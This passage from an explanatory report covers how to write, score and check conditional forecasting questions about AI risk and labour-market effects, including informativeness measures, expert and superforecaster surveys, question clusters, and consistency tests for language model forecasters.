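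Question writers then turn each event into a question that a judge can resolve. One interviewee named the arrival of AI that fits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of an advanced system that plans and understands its strategic situation. Nobody can observe that directly, so the writers asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90 per cent confident such a system existed, with a panel of experts as a backup. The writers drafted several versions of a question and looked for ways each could resolve "yes" when the feared event hadn't happened or "no" when it had. They also moved thresholds that made one answer nearly certain.

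### Measuring informativeness

An indicator question is informative if its answer would probably move someone's forecast a long way. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecast moves from p to r, the divergence in bits is

D(r, p) = r × log₂(r / p) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r) / (1 − p))

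The new forecast comes first, and swapping the two gives a different number. Informativeness is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each is:

informativeness = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

This equals the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a forecast p is −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and zero when p is 0 or 100 per cent.

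Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, the probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and otherwise it is 1 per cent. By the law of total probability, the forecast today is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 per cent. Then:

| | Forecast | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.8% | 0.184 |
| If the event happens | 10% | 0.469 |
| If it doesn't | 1% | 0.081 |
| Average after learning the answer | 2.8% | 0.158 |

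Learning the answer removes 0.026 bits on average, or about 14 per cent of today's entropy. This is the "percentage of maximum" version of the measure. The maximum is today's entropy, since the most anyone could learn is whether the catastrophe will happen. Without this adjustment, every question would look uninformative to a person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, because that person has little uncertainty to lose. (If the event does happen, the forecaster becomes less certain than before, at 0.469 bits. Uncertainty falls only on average.)

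A dramatic but very unlikely event scores badly. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance that would raise the same forecast from 2.8 to 50 per cent removes less than 1 per cent of the entropy, because it almost certainly won't happen and its absence barely lowers the forecast. An event with an even chance scores worse still if it would only move the forecast to 3.0 or 2.6 per cent.

A question about an unlikely event can still score well if much of the risk depends on that event. One superforecaster in the study put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and the chance of a particular warning sign at 0.5 per cent, but would have raised the extinction forecast to 10 per cent if the sign appeared. Since 0.5 per cent of 10 per cent is 0.05 per cent, half of the extinction risk this forecaster estimated came from futures with that warning sign. The question about the sign scored 25 per cent of the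 maximum.

### Scoring a question for two people

Informativeness describes one person's beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues use a second measure, the value of discrimination, to see whether a question would help two people agree. They define the disagreement between forecasts a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a), and calculate it for the two people's present forecasts, their forecasts if the event happens, and their forecasts if it doesn't. They then average the last two, weighted by a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, and subtract the result from the present disagreement. A positive score means the pair should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. The adversarial collaboration used the same measure to score the METR question for Blake and Yael.

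Ana and Ben, whose forecasts of large job losses are 40 and 9 per cent, show how different the two measures can be. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that companies which adopted AI early will stop hiring junior staff within two years. If they stop, her forecast of large job losses rises to 50 per cent, and if they don't, it falls to 25. Ben gives the hiring freeze a 20 per cent chance, and would move to 25 or 5 per cent. Compare this with a question about whether AI progress is rapid, using the estimates they gave earlier:

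| Question | Informativeness for Ana | Informativeness for Ben | Expected effect on their disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI progress rapid? | 30% | 5% | Grows by 11% |
| Do early adopters stop hiring junior staff? | 5% | 10% | Shrinks by 44% |

Ana would learn a great deal from the answer to the question about AI progress, but rapid progress would leave her at 70 per cent and Ben at 15. The hiring question works better because they disagree about what the answer will be and roughly agree about what it would mean. If they agreed completely about its meaning, the answer would end their dispute.

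It could also settle their advice, because both forecasts fall below the ministry's break-even probability of 30 per cent if early adopters keep hiring. Neither measure captures this effect on their advice, so the ministry has to work out the decision value of information separately.

### What the interviews produced

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10 per cent, so the 75 questions that resulted mostly reflect the concerns of people worried about that risk.

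Eight superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.25 per cent on average, rated the questions. They first spent about a minute on each one, which was enough only to filter the list, and then about 20 minutes on each question in the main survey. Eleven concerned experts, who put the risk at 17 per cent on average, rated three or six questions each.

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so a difference this large would be unlikely if both kinds were equally informative). Among questions resolving later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

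The table gives average informativeness, as a percentage of the maximum, for some of the questions on which the groups' ratings are most interesting:

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel thinks the response hasn't reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
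| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, experts find alignment very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

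Visible harm seems to change superforecasters' minds the most. Experts would also be swayed by whether anyone has solved alignment, which hardly matters to superforecasters. The same answer may move the two groups in opposite directions. If nobody has built a capable, aligned system by 2070, the average expert would become more worried and the average superforecaster less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the superforecasters would take this as a sign that nobody had built advanced AI at all.

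The experts found the questions for 2050 to 2070 about nine times as informative as those for 2030, but the answers to the later questions will come too late for decisions that have to be made soon. Superforecasters found near and distant questions about equally informative.

These ratings come from so few people that one answer can change the ranking. The superforecasters' top question for 2030, about people losing access to money and services, ranks first because one person's answer scored 25 per cent, while the other seven averaged about half a per cent. Leaving that answer out would cut the advantage over the popular questions from nine times to roughly six. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. All the superforecasters were sceptics and all the experts were worried, so the contrast between the groups may come from their views on AI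 or from the superforecasters' training.

The comparison was also fairly easy to win. Forecasting sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction, and their users favor questions that are fun to forecast. A harder test would compare the questions from the interviews with ones that a few knowledgeable people wrote about the same risk in an afternoon. If theirs did as well, the interviews would be unnecessary.

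The full process took 24 interviews, a team of question writers and two rounds of rating, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with one or two questions from each. The quick filter is an unreliable way to save effort. To check it, they kept one question drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, about AI buying goods by itself. In the full survey, experts ranked that question second among those for 2030, so the filter may well have thrown out other good ones.

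All the scores depend on people's predictions of how they would react. The institute can begin to test those predictions after 2030, when the first questions resolve, by asking the same people for new forecasts. It has posted the ultimate question and four of the best indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series, where anyone can forecast them.

### Question clusters from scenarios

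A ministry that has already written scenarios can draw indicator questions from them. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in the *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. Their example is RAND's "Triumphant China" scenario, in which China dominates the world by 2050. The questions are whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020; whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023; and when China's state television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers.

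None of these answers would reveal much about 2050 by itself. But if forecasts on all the questions move in the same direction, a government has reason to reconsider its strategy before any of the events take place. Someone who could see the future must be able to answer each question without asking for clarification, which forecasters call the clairvoyance test. For example, "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes the test, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague.

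Scoblic and Tetlock want a diverse set of questions, each of which helps tell the scenarios apart. Their growth question probably doesn't do this. China's economy hadn't grown by 10 per cent in a year since 2010, so the answer was very likely to be "no" in any of RAND's scenarios.

Diversity matters because overlapping questions make the evidence look stronger than it is. Say the labour ministry thinks Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth equally likely, and a fall in junior hiring is three times as likely in the first scenario as in the second. If hiring falls, the probability of Transformation Economy rises to 75 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 90. But if the second sign is a fall in job adverts for junior staff, it mostly repeats the first, and the probability should stay close to 75.

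The superforecasters' ratings show how large this effect can be. Judged separately, four of the top warning signs would have multiplied their average forecast of extinction by about 13, 23, 2.4 and 1.9. Together, those multipliers would raise the forecast more than a thousandfold, from 0.25 per cent to an impossible figure above 100 per cent. In a later survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked about all 16 combinations of the four signs. If every sign appeared, the superforecasters' forecast would be about 11 times as high, and if none did, about a third as high.

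The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried out clusters on its forecasting site, Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, start with three scenarios for 2025 that differ in how tense relations are between the United States and China and how well the AI industry is doing. They proceed in five steps:

1. Break each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension between the two countries.
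2. Find measurable quantities for each predictor. For tension they use trade, visas for Chinese workers, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.
3. Collect past figures and ask a crowd to forecast the next ones.
4. Compare the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend.
5. Put the differences on a common scale and average them.

For example, the crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the trend. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure from trend of 0.9. The other three measures of tension were 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so all four averaged 0.6. The crowd expected tension to rise faster than the trend implied, and Page and colleagues concluded that the scenario with a booming AI industry and calmer relations had become less likely.

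They wisely did not combine the predictors into one score for each scenario, since they had too few measures. Remote software jobs had a departure from trend of 5.2, far larger than any other measure's, and growth in remote work was a predictor of the scenario they thought was becoming less likely. Averaging each scenario's predictors would have ranked that scenario first. A large departure from trend shows that something surprising is happening, but a forecaster still has to judge how much more likely it makes each scenario.

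CSET's *Crowd performance analysis*, an early check of 16 resolved questions, suggested that the crowd might be good at spotting departures from trend. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell joined a larger forecasting programme that supports US government policy.

For the labour ministry, the best cluster would include questions about junior hiring, how long laid-off workers take to find new jobs, and how much of the profit from AI goes overseas. It would leave out most measures of AI capability, because they can't distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy.

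### When people need different questions

One objection is that no single list of questions can suit people who think about the world differently. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Molly and Rajashree Agrawal imagine two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun believes that governments are either competent or not, so once he knows how a government handled one crisis, he learns little from a question about the next. Bernice thinks each crisis tests different abilities, so she wants to know about both. She would therefore see variety in a cluster of questions that Arjun finds repetitive.

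The interview study supports this objection. Only three of the 13 questions that both groups rated were in the top half for both, and the groups had nearly opposite opinions of four others. A question can therefore have a high average score even if few people would learn much from it.

To address this, Molly and Agrawal propose that each person build a tree and then fill in forecasts on the other's. If Ana fills in Ben's tree, they can see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, what it would mean, or whether it belongs in the tree at all. This takes longer than one shared questionnaire, but it seems worthwhile for a few advisers whose disagreement is delaying a decision.

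The ministry can also follow the questions that matter most to each adviser, even if they have different models of the world, as long as both say beforehand how they would react to the answers. Ben may change his advice because of hiring and Ana because of wages, and they can still end up on the same side of the break-even probability.

### Questions written by language models

Language models could do much of this work. In a small test at a forecasting conference in 2023, Molly and Agrawal asked half the participants to write indicator questions for hard problems, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task also wrote some. The other half rated how informative each question was, without knowing which ones the model had written. The model's questions scored higher on average.

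Later systems can produce clear questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions and estimated that about 96 per cent were unambiguous and verifiable, a better rate than Metaculus achieves with human editors. Their system also resolved the questions with about 95 per cent accuracy. But the answer to a clear question may still provide no evidence about the outcome in dispute.

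The source material can also bias the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions that models write from news articles tend to be about things that happened, often in improbable detail. A forecaster who knows this can guess "yes" and do well. Some systems avoid this problem by writing questions about the future, but over very short periods. The system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) writes questions that resolve within 24 hours. These are convenient for training a forecasting model but don't help much with a dispute about the 2030s.

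*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) starts from research papers instead. Language models draft questions from a paper's claims, and other models score the drafts, remove duplicates, and look for loopholes. From six sources on subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, the system drafted over 300 questions and kept 16, at a typical cost of $15 to $30. For one cybersecurity paper, it cut 75 drafts to 15, then 5, then 3. The filters favour questions that are uncertain, important and neglected, but don't measure how much the answer would change anyone's view of an ultimate question.

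Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of that in *CruxBench*. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had eight language models write an indicator question for each, to resolve within a given 30-day period. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the market price changed between the 24 hours before the indicator resolved and the 24 hours after. Each indicator resolves only one way, so only one of the two possible price moves can be observed. But if market prices are well calibrated, the average of the observed moves over many questions gives a fair estimate of how informative the indicators are.

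| Source of the question | Average informativeness in bits |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen moment | 0.007 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model | 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 |
| The largest price move, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than a random moment. The hindsight figure is an unfair target, because some large price moves are noise or come from events nobody could have foreseen. Still, the best model's questions seem to have been useful. When Dai and colleagues gave other models the answers to these questions, those models' average Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

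The eight models' scores correlated strongly with their general ability (0.90), and all eight are older than today's best, so current models can probably write better questions. It is less clear that they would do so for long-range disputes. A market price can move for reasons unrelated to the indicator question, and no market gives a trustworthy price for extinction by 2100. For now, an organisation with a distant ultimate question could have models draft many candidate indicator questions and people on each side of the dispute rate them.

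Someone also has to check the wording, because two questions about nearly the same event can differ enormously in value. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of December. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The market moved when police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits. The labour ministry could make the same mistake by asking about the official unemployment rate when job adverts would show the change months earlier.

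## Writing conditional questions and checking that the answers are consistent

Once the labour ministry knows which indicators its advisers care about, it has to write conditional questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Both events must be worded precisely enough that everyone forecasts the same thing and a judge can score the forecasts later. The ministry can also check each adviser's answers for consistency straight away, years before any of the events take place.

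### The parts of a usable question

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives a template with five parts. Jason Abaluck is a Yale economist who also worked on the economists' survey. He wants regulators to act on conditional forecasts, so he thinks each one should be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. His example concerns a future OpenAI model:

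| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and threshold | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world, counting human deaths |
| Causal role | The incident wouldn't have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

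Question writers can easily forget to require that GPT-7 played a causal role in the incident. Without that requirement, an attack that terrorists planned with another company's model would count, and so would an incident that happened before OpenAI released GPT-7.

Even this careful example has gaps. If OpenAI gave its next major model another name, the condition would never hold. Abaluck lists three safeguards as examples: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk queries, and giving different users different levels of access. A judge wouldn't know how to rule if OpenAI adopted only two of them. The fixed deadline is also a problem, because a release in January 2028 would leave 17 months for an incident, while a release at the end of May would leave 12. It would be better to set the deadline at 12 months after release.

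The template also doesn't account for the judge, who may struggle to decide whether GPT-7 contributed substantially. Karger and colleagues were more thorough about this in their survey. For economic growth, they named the official data series and gave the formula for converting it to a yearly rate. For the leading AI company's revenue, they said they would use the median estimate from at least three reputable news outlets if there was no official figure. They also told respondents to enter −100 per cent for growth if they thought human economic activity would cease.

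A question writer also has to decide what to compare the condition with. The opposite of Abaluck's condition covers several futures, because OpenAI might release GPT-7 with the safeguards, release it after the deadline, or never release it, in which case GPT-7 can't contribute to any incident. Someone who wants to know how much the safeguards matter should therefore write a second question in which OpenAI releases the same model by the same date with all three safeguards in place.

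### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose one of the ministry's advisers says, "If AI keeps improving this fast, a lot of office workers will lose their jobs." The ministry could turn this into a question about the United States, which has good data, in six steps:

1. Condition. "Improving this fast" needs a measure. METR estimates the length of software task that AI models complete about half the time, which had reached 27 hours for public models by November 2026. The ministry picks 320 hours, or about two months of full-time work, before 1 January 2028.
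2. Outcome and threshold. "A lot" becomes a fall of at least 10 per cent in the number of people employed.
3. Deadline. The ministry compares the last quarter of 2029 with the last quarter of 2027. The comparison starts only as the time allowed for the condition runs out, so earlier layoffs don't count.
4. Scope. "Office workers" becomes people in office and administrative support jobs in the United States.
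5. Causal role. Nobody could say which of a million missing jobs disappeared because of AI, so the ministry counts a fall from any cause. It will ask the same question for slower AI progress and compare the answers.
6. Judge. The US government's Current Population Survey settles the outcome, and METR's published estimates settle the condition. If METR stops publishing them before 2028, the question is void.

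The resulting question is, "If METR reports before 1 January 2028 that a public AI model can complete software tasks of at least 320 hours half the time, will the number of people in US office and administrative support jobs be at least 10 per cent lower in the last quarter of 2029 than in the last quarter of 2027?"

The adviser may object that this leaves out lawyers and accountants, or that a 6 per cent fall would still be a lot. The ministry can then change the scope or the threshold. It may also find that the adviser had never settled on a meaning.

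Only one of the two branches can be scored. If METR reports no such model, the forecasts for rapid improvement can't be checked against an outcome. Forecasters should therefore answer both branches and also say how likely the condition is. The ministry can then score their forecasts of the condition and of whichever branch applies.

### Events, scenarios and scores as conditions

Abaluck's condition is a single event, the release of a model. A judge can usually decide quickly whether such an event has happened, but the condition leaves most of the world unspecified. One forecaster may imagine a GPT-7 slightly better than its predecessor, while another may imagine a superhuman virologist. Their forecasts will then differ even if they agree about everything else.

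A scenario that bundles many abilities together describes more of the world, which helps people forecast growth or employment, but usually only part of it will come true. Karger and colleagues dealt with this by describing an imaginary panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists who vote at the end of 2030 for the scenario that best matches the world. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. Unless there is a tie, one scenario wins however uneven progress has been. But respondents had to predict how the panel would vote as well as what AI would be able to do.

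A forecaster who assumes that everything in a scenario's description comes true may answer a different question from the one the panel would settle. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, in 14 of which the panel would choose the rapid scenario. In four of those 14, the whole description comes true and the economy grows by 5 per cent a year. In the other ten, AI is superb at software and research but robots are still clumsy, and growth is 3 per cent. The forecaster would answer 5 per cent, but average growth across all 14 is (4 × 5 + 10 × 3) / 14, or about 3.6 per cent.

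Many people seem to expect uneven progress. When survey respondents departed from the scenario descriptions in their written explanations, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

One remedy is to specify how much of the bundle has to come true. In another of the survey's questions, a single household robot has to do at least four of five chores (handling the dishwasher, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming) as well as the median person, succeeding in more than 99 per cent of attempts. Another remedy is to split the bundle. A labour ministry could ask separately about futures with and without capable robots, but the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable. The survey's scenarios cover five areas (research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics), and even two levels of each would make 32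 branches.

A condition based on a score can't be partly true, because a model either reaches 320 hours or it doesn't. The same goes for an index that merges many benchmarks into one number, provided that the question says which version to use, because the publisher may later add tests or recalculate old scores.

But a score can be hard to interpret. Two models with the same index score may be good at different things, and an economist may not know how a 320-hour model would affect an insurance company. METR has also warned that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so nobody may be able to test whether a model has reached a threshold far above today's scores. For a question about jobs, a sensible compromise is to use a score to decide whether the condition is met and add a paragraph on what a model with that score could probably do. That paragraph should be labelled as background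 so that the condition doesn't become another bundle.

### Forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The largest recent set of conditional forecasts about AI risks comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered for slow and for rapid AI progress by 2030. Their median forecasts were:

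| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's headline is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is 12.5. Multiplying the slow-progress forecast for 2030 by five gives 0.4 per cent, less than half the experts' forecast for rapid progress.

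The high ratio comes from the years up to 2030. Between 2030 and 2050, the forecasts add 0.92 percentage points of risk under slow progress and 4 under rapid progress, a ratio of about 4.3. This pattern makes sense because AI in the slow scenario is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and could hardly kill a tenth of humanity. But slow progress up to 2030 doesn't rule out very powerful AI in 2045, so the risk in the slow scenario can partly catch up. The ratio of 12.5 is also fragile, because it would fall to 10 if the median slow forecast were 0.1 per cent instead of 0.08.

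For most decisions, the difference matters more than the ratio. A safety measure that halves the risk removes 0.5 percentage points by 2030 if progress is rapid and 5 by 2100, and a ministry would compare these amounts with the cost.

The summary gives no forecast for moderate progress, which most experts think is most likely, so it doesn't give the overall risk. We can still estimate it roughly. Karger and colleagues report that in the panel's February 2026 wave, the median expert gave about a 24 per cent chance to slow progress, 50 to moderate and 20 to rapid. If we scale these probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and assume that the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2 and 10 per cent, the overall risk is roughly 4 to 8 per cent.

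The word "related" in "AI-related catastrophe" also affected the answers. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial, separate risks. The first group might count a war in which both armies use AI for planning as AI-related, but the second might not. The question should settle such cases by stating what causal role AI must have played.

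Under slow progress, the median share attributed to AI was about 30 per cent. If the AI part is 2 per cent and makes up 30 per cent of the total, the total is a little under 7 per cent and the non-AI part is a little under 5. Under rapid progress, the non-AI part is also about 5 per cent. So experts apparently think either that rapid progress would hardly change the danger from other causes, or that AI would prevent other disasters about as much as it would worsen them. This calculation combines separate medians, so it is only weak evidence.

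Another question in the same wave shows how one word, in this case "initial", can change which events count. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released them, so the order didn't count. Anyone who reads the forecast as the chance of a government blocking access to an AI model will underestimate that chance.

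### Common errors in writing conditions

The panel's forecasts of cybercrime illustrate a problem with dates. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. For later years, the median expert expected these reported losses, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 | 24% |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 | 43% |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 | 52% |

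The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but two of these three outcomes come earlier, and AI capabilities in 2030 can't affect fraud in 2026. The forecasts may still be reasonable, because if progress is rapid, AI was probably already more useful to criminals in 2026. But the $6 billion gap for 2026 is then a clue about which scenario the world is in, not a measure of the damage the rapid scenario would cause.

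The economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 have the same defect. They cover the five years to the beginning of 2030, but the panel doesn't vote on the condition until the end of that year, after all of the forecast growth has occurred. The economists' forecasts for 2045 to 2050 don't have this problem.

A catastrophe can even prevent the condition from being met. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity in 2028, AI research would probably slow down or stop, and the world of 2030 wouldn't match the rapid scenario. A forecaster who took the wording literally would therefore give a very low probability of a catastrophe before 2030 under rapid progress. The experts who said 1 per cent may have been thinking of a world on course for rapid progress. The simplest fix is to count only outcomes after the condition's date, for example from 2031 to 2035.

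Near-impossible conditions also make poor questions. If a condition has a 1 per cent chance, about 99 out of 100 questions like it will be void. The answers are also very sensitive to rounding. If a forecaster puts the chance of both the condition and the outcome happening at 0.2 per cent, the conditional forecast is 20 per cent. At 0.3 per cent it is 30 per cent, though hardly anyone can tell 0.2 from 0.3. A nearly certain condition causes the same problems for the question about what happens if the condition is not met.

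Branches can also overlap. Suppose a ministry asks for forecasts under three conditions: AI can do all freelance software work, robots can do most housework, or neither happens. An adviser gives these conditions probabilities of 30, 20 and 60 per cent. They add up to 110 because the 10 per cent chance that both happen is counted twice. The adviser has made no mistake, but the ministry can't use the numbers as weights. It could limit the first two branches to futures in which only one happens and add a fourth for futures in which both do, or it could use a best-match rule.

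If the two branches get nearly the same forecast, the condition may be irrelevant. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting software, calls this a real finding. It can be, but an average can also hide disagreement. The adversarial collaboration's participants, for example, were split over whether fast economic growth makes catastrophe more or less likely. When a group is split this way, its average forecasts for the two branches may be similar even though most members think growth affects the risk.

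### Checking one answer against another

The economists' growth forecasts for 2050 nearly satisfy the law of total probability, since the weighted average of about 2.6 per cent is close to their direct forecast of 2.5. Other forecasts in the survey fit less well:

| Forecast for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
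| AI experts, growth | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Economists, labour force participation | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The AI experts' gap of 0.7 points looks like a contradiction, but medians don't have to obey the law. One reason is that the median of a group may come from different people in different columns. Take three forecasters who all think slow and rapid progress equally likely, and whose answers are each perfectly consistent:

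| | Growth if slow | Growth if rapid | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Third forecaster | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The average of the two conditional medians is 2.5 per cent, but the overall median is 3.

The other reason, which applies even to one person, is that the law holds for averages, while the survey asked for medians, the values that growth is equally likely to fall above or below. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth and a 20 per cent chance of 6 per cent growth has an average forecast of 2.8 per cent and a median of 2 per cent. A small chance of a very high outcome puts the median below the average, and a small chance of a very low one puts it above. The gaps in the survey go in these directions. AI experts thought very high growth possible under rapid progress,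 and their direct forecast is below the weighted average. Economists thought a very steep fall in participation possible, and their direct forecast is above theirs.

Group medians are therefore unreliable for detecting inconsistency, and an analyst should check each person's answers separately. Karger and colleagues did this with seven tests. Some flagged unusual answers, such as growth above 30 per cent a year or scenarios in an unexpected order. Another compared each person's direct forecast with the weighted average of their conditional forecasts, but it was so lenient that someone whose direct forecast was 2.5 per cent would have failed only if the weighted average was more than 12.5 percentage points away. It therefore caught little apart from typing errors.

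A stricter test required the direct forecast to lie between the lowest and highest of the three conditional forecasts. If someone expects growth of 2, 3 or 4 per cent depending on the scenario, an overall forecast of 5 per cent would be inconsistent. The rule holds for medians as well as averages, so it suits a survey like this one.

The researchers emailed experts and superforecasters about answers that failed any test and invited them to correct mistakes, but told them to keep any answer they meant. They then removed forecasts that still failed the range test. For growth, this left 64 of 69 economists but only 261 of 401 members of the public, whom the researchers had not asked to revise their answers. The checks made little difference to the results. For example, the economists' median forecast of growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent.

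The ministry can do the same with its own advisers in a few minutes. When an adviser's numbers conflict, the ministry should ask which one the adviser trusts least before adjusting the overall forecast, because the adviser may have thought harder about the branches than about the overall forecast, or the other way round.

### Consistency checks for language models

These checks are easy to run on software, which can answer thousands of related questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tried ten of them on models from 2024 to test whether a forecaster's consistency, which can be measured before any questions resolve, predicts its accuracy.

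They measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster says 50 per cent for an event and 60 per cent for its opposite, and will buy $1 bets at those odds, a trader can sell the forecaster both bets for $1.10. Exactly one of them pays out, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever happens. The researchers used a more elaborate betting rule that penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 100 per cent. Answers of 89 and 1 per cent add up to 90, so they are also 10 points off, but by this measure they are between five and six times as bad. This is useful for questions about AI catastrophes, where most of the probabilities are small.

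The most successful check used the product rule, under which the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. For example, the panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2035 if it came at all. These answers imply a chance of about 31 per cent by 2035, so a forecaster who gave both but said 45 per cent when asked directly about 2035 would be inconsistent.

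On 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, models that broke the product rule less also had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. On questions that the researchers generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. By the same measure of inconsistency, violations of the law of total probability were much less correlated with Brier scores, at 0.20 on the first set of questions and −0.11 on the second. With a second, statistical measure of inconsistency, the correlations for that law were 0.77 and 0.06.

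Consistency is linked to accuracy partly because better models tend to do better on both. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 on the market questions, though less strongly than results on the product rule check did. The market comparison included only 14 combinations of model and prompt, so the exact figures could easily change with other models.

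Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, failed the product-rule check on 41 per cent of the sets of market questions and 66 per cent of the sets of news questions. A failure means an error at least as bad as giving an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite 60 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced o1-mini, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the inconsistencies with a program that asked a model several related questions and shifted its answers to the nearest consistent set. The answers became more consistent on the checks that the program used, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. This isn't very surprising, because consistent forecasts can still be useless. For example, a forecaster who says 50 per cent to every question gives the same answer however the question is worded,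 gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, and satisfies the law of total probability.

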